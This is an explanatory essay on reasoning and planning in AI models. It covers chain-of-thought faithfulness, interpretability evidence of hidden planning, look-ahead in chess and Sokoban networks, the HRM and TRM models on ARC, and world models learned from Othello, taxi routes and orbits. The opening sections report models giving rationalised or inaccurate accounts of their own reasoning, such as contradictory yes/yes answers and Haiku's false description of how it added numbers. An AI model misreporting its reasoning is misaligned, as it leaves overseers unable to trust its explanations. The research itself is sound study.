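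The mismatch also occurs without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports unfaithful answers to 16.3% of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. In these cases the model seems to settle on an answer before writing an argument for it.

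But a model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer even if the chain leaves something out. A pupil may need a page of long division to get an answer, even if the page doesn't record a glance at a neighbour's paper. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* similarly compares written steps to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than to a narrative of everything that influenced the answer. A comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* adds that following a hint takes so little work that a model can do it in a single pass. On a problem with many dependent steps, the model would have little choice but to write them down.

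A more direct test alters the steps. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If a planted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using that step. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, treats faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the steps.

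### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall of facts and those that take several steps. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. The recall questions came from MMLU, and the multi-step questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

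Researchers tried to predict the model's final answer at each point in its written steps. One method used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that answer from the network's internal numbers. Another interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. For comparison, a second language model read the text so far and judged whether the first had settled on an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, but R1 still went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy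 rose as the text went on. A gap of zero means that the text and the internal state advanced together. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

So the same model can need its written steps for hard questions but not need most of them for easy ones. Difficulty also depends on the model. Smaller versions of R1 needed more of their written steps on MMLU, presumably because they knew fewer of the facts.

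These results bear on the "aha" moments in which a reasoning model appears to notice a mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing inside a model corresponds to such a moment, because the only change is one more token in the text it reads. But R1 appeared to change its mind on a question about printing an item in Python 3. It first favoured an answer based on Python 2, then wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were together about twice as common per step in responses where the probe had not been confident throughout as in those where it had (0.045 against 0.020). Most were reconsiderations. This is some evidence that the words track real uncertainty, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that such turning points occur "almost exclusively"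 alongside large shifts. The researchers also found no consistent timing between such phrases and changes in the probe's confidence.

Decorative steps also appear outside recall tasks. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured how much individual steps affected the answer, mainly in mathematics, and found that only a small share had much influence. Influential and decorative steps often alternated within one solution. The measure is approximate and can miss some ways a step matters, for example when several steps work together.

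Decorative steps can mislead users because they look convincing. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could not check the answers themselves and were more likely to accept wrong ones if they saw the model's steps or a summary of them. The researchers advise verifying the solution, as an external checker does with a plan.

### Finding a feature and changing it

If a model can settle on an answer before it writes anything, some of the work must happen in its latent representations. These are hard to read because a single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of part of the model using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of these units is called a feature. Researchers read the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly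 and give it a label such as "Texas" or "rhymes with -ayed".

The label researchers give a feature is only a guess until they change the feature and observe what happens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active as it produced the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

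Interventions like these give stronger evidence than a probe, which can pick up information the model never uses. But the transcoder is an imperfect copy, and it does not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

In one of those cases, the model's written account differed from its hidden computation. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that it must end in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had done this, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned the schoolbook explanation from text and its own method from training, and nothing in training required the two to agree.

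### The rabbit at the end of the line

Writing rhyming verse is a small test of planning, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and also follow naturally from the words before it. A model could improvise until the end of the line and then look for a rhyme, or choose the rhyme before writing the line.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they activated "green" instead, it wrote one ending in "green". The same changes had no effect at any other position.

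The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In another poem, the model normally followed the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". When the researchers activated "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", changing the whole line to suit the new ending. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word they had activated 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed the relevant features.

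This refutes a common argument against language models, that a system trained to predict the next token can consider only the next token. But the plan is very short. *What's the plan?* (2026) notes that rhyming takes only limited planning ability and that fairly simple programs have written verse successfully.

### Planning forward and backward

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. For them, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

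1. It causes the model to produce that word or idea later (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

The second condition excludes many apparent plans. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital. Predicting a model's future output is not enough to show that it has a plan either. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has no plan, yet anyone can predict what it will print next.

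The simplest test was to complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so to write "an" correctly the model has to anticipate the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All of them did well when the right word was "a", which is more common in English, but the two smallest always wrote "a". Performance on "an" improved in the mid-sized models, but only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

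In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely. Switching them off lowered the probability of "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five raised that probability sharply. This worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have a weak version of the same mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the features simply happened to favour the token "an". When they blocked the features' effects on the rest of the network, most of the influence on "an" disappeared, so most of it must pass through intermediate features.

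Couplets gave a different result. Given 985 opening lines, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a strict rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually started the second line with little preparation. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then caused it to retrieve the sound from the first line and select a matching word.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each line and asked the model to supply it while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model succeeded equally often with the altered line and the original, so the earlier words in the altered line were no better suited to the new rhyme. In a few poems, the largest models seemed to plan a short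 phrase such as "in the night", but planning several words ahead was rare.

The Claude and Qwen results need not conflict, because the models differ in training and probably in size. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in three model families at more than ten sizes. A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when they altered the models' internal states, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. Studies that rely on probes alone therefore probably overstate how much models plan.

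Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning appears late. In ordinary training, a model always sees the correct preceding text. If it fails to write "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, so the model never has to deal with the results of planning badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output exposes it to those results and might encourage more planning. They didn't test that, and the models whose internals they examined were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

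### Look-ahead without a search program

Games show more clearly what training can produce, because it is easier to define how far ahead a player looks. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which proposes a move in one pass.

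They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. Altering the network's internal state at the squares of future moves disrupted its choice far more than altering it at most other squares. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position.

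*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override the look-ahead in Leela's network. The network's training also limits what the result shows, because the network learns from games in which the full program searches, and so learns to match the choices of a player that looks ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that learned only from reward, with no such teacher. Its designers gave it neither a search procedure nor a model of what its actions do. They used probes to find internal plans for where the agent would move and push the boxes, and changing those plans changed its behaviour. Its learned method resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time. The plans appeared at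 about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computing time. The agent is recurrent, meaning it passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it has more opportunity to refine a plan than a network that makes one pass.

### Is a few moves ahead a plan?

The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone to compare possible futures in its own internal representations, which is roughly where LeCun says search should happen. This result is hard to explain for those who say that networks only match patterns. Lake and colleagues allowed for networks like this one, which acquire structure nobody built in.

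Critics who stress hierarchy have a good reply. Russell, who co-wrote the Leela paper, complains about levels of abstraction, and he never claimed that machines cannot look ahead. A chess network that looks seven moves ahead still works only at the level of individual moves. The rabbit couplet comes closer to hierarchical planning, since the model settles the ending first and then fills in the rest, but the verse form determines which word to settle first. In a research project or a house move, deciding what to settle first is a large part of the problem.

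The abilities are also narrow. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose "an" before "accountant" and to rhyme couplets, and concluded that models learn to plan one task at a time, where planning helps in training. The critics would expect a planner to work out the steps to a goal it had never encountered.

A defender of reasoning models can answer that hidden plans do not need to be long. A model could write its coarse plan in words, read it back and use hidden planning only for the next phrase or step. The GPQA results are compatible with this, since the written steps there contributed to the answers. But these experiments examined either the text or short internal plans, and none followed one long plan from the text into the network and back.

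## An architecture built in layers: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Training, not design, produced the hidden plans in Claude, Qwen and the Sokoban agent, and most were short. If a lack of planning levels holds these systems back, a network built with them should do better. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, published such a network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It is small enough for outsiders to retrain with parts removed, so researchers have been able to test which parts matter.

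### Puzzles made of coloured grids

The model became known for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids made of coloured cells, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

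In the first pair of an invented example, the input contains three grey bars, which are two, five and three cells tall. In the output, the tallest bar is red and the others are blue. In the second pair, four grey bars lie on their sides, and again the longest turns red and the rest turn blue. The new grid has five grey bars, some upright and some lying down. A solver who understands the rule paints the longest one red and the other four blue. The next puzzle will have a different rule, so remembering this one is little help.

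ARC-AGI-2, published in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A rule may combine several steps or depend on context. In a harder version of the bar puzzle, for instance, a symbol in the corner might determine whether the longest or shortest bar turns red.

### Two modules and an outer loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took their design from the brain, where some areas work more slowly than others and combine information over longer periods. HRM solves a puzzle in five steps:

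1. It turns the input grid into lists of numbers.
2. A fast module updates its own numbers (its state) twice, using the grid and the state of a slow module, which stays fixed meanwhile.
3. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
4. Steps 2 and 3 happen once more, and the network then reads a complete answer grid from the slow state.
5. The network computes one score for stopping and one for continuing. If it continues, it makes another pass through steps 2 to 4, starting from the states it has reached. It can make up to 16 passes.

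Wang and colleagues meant the slow module to plan and the fast one to work out the details. Each module has four layers, but the puzzle goes through 384 layers, counting repeats, over 16 passes. HRM gains depth this way without writing out any steps, which looped transformers can also do in theory.

During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the network straight away, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has so far. It also learns to set the stopping score by predicting whether the current answer is right. Stopping early mainly saves time in training, because the finished model always makes all 16 passes.

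HRM has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 tasks, with no text. Wang and colleagues reported that it solved 40.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. They quoted scores of 34.5% for o3-mini and 21.2% for Claude 3.7, both large reasoning models. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard sudokus, while three large language models solved none.

Wang and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the hierarchy was responsible. First, an ordinary transformer of the same size scored only 21.0%. But HRM also differed from it in learned stopping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Second, after training, HRM's slow state varied in about three times as many independent ways as its fast state, which resembles a difference between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. They acknowledge that the second finding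 is only a correlation.

### What happens without the levels

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, checked the claim in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for so small a model but said the second showed no meaningful progress. The drop from the claimed public score, which ARC Prize gives as 41%, was larger than usual, but too small to suggest that HRM had merely fitted the public tasks. The headline comparison with o3-mini no longer holds, however, because o3-mini's 34.5% came from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks, and HRM's score on hidden tasks is lower.

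ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the repeated passes. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. With a single pass, the two performed equally well. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), Renee Ge, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one to eight layers. Their version did about as well as the original.

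The outer loop, which repeats the whole pass, made a much bigger difference. Allowing two passes in training instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one in the test still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Training the network to correct its own answers apparently improved its first answer too.

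Repetition might have helped HRM only because the extra passes added computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, tested this by holding computation constant. A transformer with 32 different layers solved 23.75% of ARC-AGI-1 with one answer per puzzle. A transformer with four layers, each used eight times, solved 40.0% with an eighth of the parameters. This is good evidence that reusing the same layers helps on these puzzles.

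### One network with two layers

In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) of Samsung removed more parts. In her simpler account of the two states, the slow state is just the current answer and the fast state holds working notes. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network, which updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It does this three times per pass, again for up to 16 passes. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

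She also changed one part at a time and tested each version on the hard sudokus:

| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4 |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5 |
| HRM itself | 55.0 |

The shortcut is that HRM is trained as if only the last update of each state had produced the answer. TRM's training instead traces errors back through the last seven updates, and this change mattered more than any choice about levels.

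Two states worked much better than one, so some separation helps. But keeping rough work separate from the answer isn't the same as planning at two levels of detail, and splitting the rough work into more states made the results worse.

### The identifier of each puzzle

Neither model is given a puzzle's example pairs when it solves the puzzle. ARC Prize found that HRM receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. In the invented puzzle, it would receive five grey bars and a code, with no sign that the longest bar should turn red. It has to learn beforehand which rule goes with the code, by training on the example pairs. The 960 training tasks therefore included the 400 test tasks, with their examples but without their answers. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, so most of its ability came from the test tasks' own examples rather than from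 practice on other puzzles.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a published version of TRM a blank or random code instead of the correct one, and its score fell from 40% to zero. A person who had never seen the examples would fail too, so this result alone is weak evidence about TRM's ability to reason. It does confirm that this version cannot solve a new puzzle without further training. The study reports no overlap between test codes and training codes, which is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's finding that HRM, whose approach TRM follows, can handle only codes that were used in its training.

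The codes also add to the size of these models. TRM stores a code of 512 numbers for every altered copy of every puzzle. With 960 tasks and up to 1,000 copies of each, that could come to nearly half a billion numbers, about 70 times the network's own 7 million parameters. Even with the codes included, TRM is tiny beside a leading language model, but much of TRM's information about each rule may be stored in them.

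The altered copies are rotated, reflected or shifted, or have their colours swapped. At test time TRM solves up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle, undoes the changes and chooses the most common answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM solved 29.25% of the puzzles when given only the original grid and 40% with voting. Similar voting let a small language model complete a million Tower of Hanoi moves. The voting takes place outside the network and is not part of its architecture.

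In the same tests, with voting, TRM's answer was already right 38.25% of the time after the first step of its recursion, and later steps raised this only to 40.5%. Wang and colleagues had also found that extra passes add little on ARC, and suggested that most solutions need only a few changes to the grid. On Sudoku, however, extra passes raise the score considerably.

### Refinement or guessing?

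Wang and colleagues thought HRM's successive answers to a sudoku resembled a search that backs up from dead ends. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, describe a less orderly process on a single hard puzzle, where the error usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many passes and then either vanishes in one step or never does. The model can get stuck on a wrong answer that has few conflicts. Averaged over many sudokus, the error still falls smoothly with each pass.

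HRM also failed on some sudokus with only one blank cell, and it often found the correct answer to an easy puzzle but then changed it to a wrong one. A search that checked its results would have stopped once it found the correct answer. Ren and Liu traced the problem to training only on very hard puzzles. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training fixed it and raised the score on hard sudokus from 54.5% to 59.9%. They then gave HRM more chances to guess, by varying the puzzle's form and combining several saved versions of the model, which raised the score to 96.9%.

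Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, prefer to call the process refinement. Their curves show steady improvement over 16 passes, but these curves are averages over many puzzles. Ren and Liu saw the same smooth trend in their own averages, so both accounts can be right.

Rodrigues and Kang also tested what each module does by altering its state. In sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Freezing it early reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the fast state had little effect. In mazes, replacing the fast state partway through with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last pass. So the slow module did not consistently act as a planner. In their sudoku comparison, a transformer with a single repeated state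 did slightly better than HRM.

### Different speeds without different levels

One of HRM's ideas, that some parts of the state should change faster than others, has held up better. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reduces TRM to one state and one loop, but makes some numbers in the state change quickly and others slowly. The network uses all of them in its computation and takes the answer only from the slower half. The paper reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

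Their model solved 91.2% of the hard sudokus. It solved 81.9% when all its internal numbers changed at the same moderate speed, and 55.0% when every number was replaced at each step. That last version solved more than 99% of its training puzzles, so it had mostly memorised them. Glass and colleagues think slow numbers help prevent this because a hastily computed result cannot reach the answer directly. If they are right, the difference in speed keeps a small network with little training data from memorising, which is useful but unrelated to setting subgoals.

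### Small models and large ones

The table compares scores on the two benchmarks. The small models' results come from public tasks, and the language models' 2025 results come from the leaderboard. Every model gets two attempts except the Universal Reasoning Model, the full version of Gao and colleagues' repeated transformer, which gets one.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
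| Ordinary transformer, trained like HRM | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Glass and colleagues' single-state model | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 with thinking | 66.7 | 16.0 |

When TRM appeared, it beat most of the large models that Jolicoeur-Martineau listed, though not Grok 4. Large models have since overtaken it. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. A large model can also attempt a new puzzle without retraining, because it reads the example pairs in its prompt. But it has learned from far more data, and the puzzle format has been public since 2019, so its developers may have trained it on many similar puzzles. HRM and TRM still perform remarkably well for models trained on about 1,000 tasks.

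Large reasoning models also gain depth through repetition, but they do it by rereading the text they write, while HRM reuses its internal states. Repetition accounts for far more of HRM's score than its two levels do.

This is only weak evidence against the kind of hierarchy Russell has in mind. HRM's modules differ in how often they update, but its training did not require the slow one to set subgoals for the fast one. Most ARC solutions need few steps, so good subgoals could not save much work. Hierarchy can help more when a system has to choose long sequences of actions, and it has helped in learned world models.

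## Prediction: taxi routes, orbits and forecasting tournaments

A planner has to predict the results of its actions, while a language model learns to predict text. Some researchers think a network trained this way acquires a model of whatever produced the text, because such a model makes the next token easier to predict. Others expect it to learn only surface regularities. This is hard to test with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the process that produced it. So researchers have trained networks on sequences from worlds with known rules, including a board game, a street map and simulated solar systems.

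### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small transformers on such lists. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the networks never saw a board or a rule. After training on 20 million random games, a network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. Its error rate was 0.02%.

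They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal numbers. The best probe misread about 1.7% of squares, while probes of an untrained network misread about 26%. To check whether the network used this information, they altered the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

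Later work strengthened this result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Using those labels, a much simpler probe can recover the board from the network's internal state, and adding a single list of numbers to that state can change the board it represents. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy.

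### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns until each holds 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. A better test has to cover longer sequences of moves.

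Researchers trained transformers on taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of a code for the start, a code for the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic and a third from random wandering. On new trips, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

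The main test used pairs of rides that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, so any continuation possible after one was also possible after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first ride and checked whether it also accepted them after the second. If it rejected any of them, the pair failed. In a separate test, software sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one, as might happen if a road were closed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed, and the percentage of routes that stayed valid when each turn had a 0%, 1%, 10% or 75% chance of random replacement.

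| Training rides | Pairs passed | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route required one. Even the network trained on random wandering produced a tangled map, with streets labelled north-west that ran east and links that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

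### A good map and a lost taxi

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random wandering and found a good map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed its internal position to an intersection next to the destination, it gave the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, and in none without the change. When they set the internal position and supplied a turn, the intersection that became most active next was the correct one for 76.6% of streets.

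The network therefore has a working world model for most streets. This counts against LeCun's remark that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, at least as a claim about what next-token training can produce.

The network made errors because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long rides the pattern for the current position weakens until another can become stronger. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The routes used to produce the tangled map were also unusually hard, with a median distance of 32 turns between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position, the share of these rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.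 Success in their detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, leaving much of that weakness in place.

Here a mostly sound map produced bad routes, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a bad process can produce right answers. But this was true of only one of the three networks. The two trained on shortest routes gave excellent directions without a usable map of most of the city. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections in those networks.

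Design also made some difference. A narrower network with the same number of layers handled detours better than the original. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a training method in which a network also predicts its own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, the method raised the share of streets a probe could recover from 82% to 95%, but the share of rides without illegal turns rose only from 96.7% to 97.3%.

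### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall and causes the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

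They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact). They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. A network that already computed forces should need few examples, but this one did badly.

To find out what rule its answers followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions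 and velocities. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so these five are better read as a sign that the network followed no simple law than as laws it had learned.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up.

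They also varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The reason lies in how a planet moves over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

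The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. In the experiment's units, with a time step of 0.2, this pull shifts the planet by 0.04 at a distance of 1 from the sun and by 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network given only two positions has to compute this shift, and Newton's law is the simplest way to do so.

However, the network that saw more positions made better predictions, so training for prediction alone favoured Kepler's model over Newton's. The researchers limited the other network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their task was also easier than Vafa and colleagues', because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. Still, the experiment supports Goyal and Bengio's argument that a good built-in assumption can replace a great deal of data, since Vafa and colleagues' network had trained on 20 billion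 tokens without learning the force.

An ellipse is a good model of a lone planet's orbit, but it fails on a new question, such as what would happen if a second star passed nearby.

### Observing and intervening

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) says that a useful world model must predict how an intervention would change its surroundings, as well as which observations occur together. These predictions can differ when a hidden factor influences both an action and its apparent result, which statisticians call confounding.

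Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups, yet patients who took it recovered less often overall, because they were sicker to begin with. A system that knows only who took the drug would be right to predict a 58% chance of recovery for those who did. But if the doctors gave the drug to everyone, 70% would recover (the average of 50% and 90%), and if they gave it to nobody, 60% would. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this difference as P(recovery | drug) = 0.58 and P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.70. If the records leave out severity,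 adding a million more of the same kind will make the 58% figure more precise but won't show that 70% would recover if everyone took the drug.

One reply is that text contains more than passive records. It includes reports of clinical trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, as well as laboratory notes, recipes and forum posts about which new part fixed a boiler. A language model can learn the results of these interventions from such accounts. It may also learn how to experiment. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert's experiments, and the agents could then run their own experiments to discover causal links that had not appeared in training.

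Another reply is that models no longer learn only from text. During reinforcement learning with tools, a coding model changes a line, runs the tests and learns from the effect of its change. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. The theorem doesn't establish whether any present system meets that condition. A model can also get feedback quickly and cheaply from software, but not from trying treatments on patients.

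The taxi and Othello networks offer some evidence that the variety of recorded actions matters. Confounding was not the problem, because a given turn always leads to the same place. But shortest routes show only the results of good turns, while random wandering also shows the results of bad ones. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested Li's Othello networks in 2024. When software replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for a network trained on championship games. The championship network was trained on far fewer games, which could explain much of the difference. A lack of data is a weaker explanation for the taxi results, because the network trained on routes with traffic did badly even with 31 million rides.

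### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test predictions about real-world events that haven't happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data.

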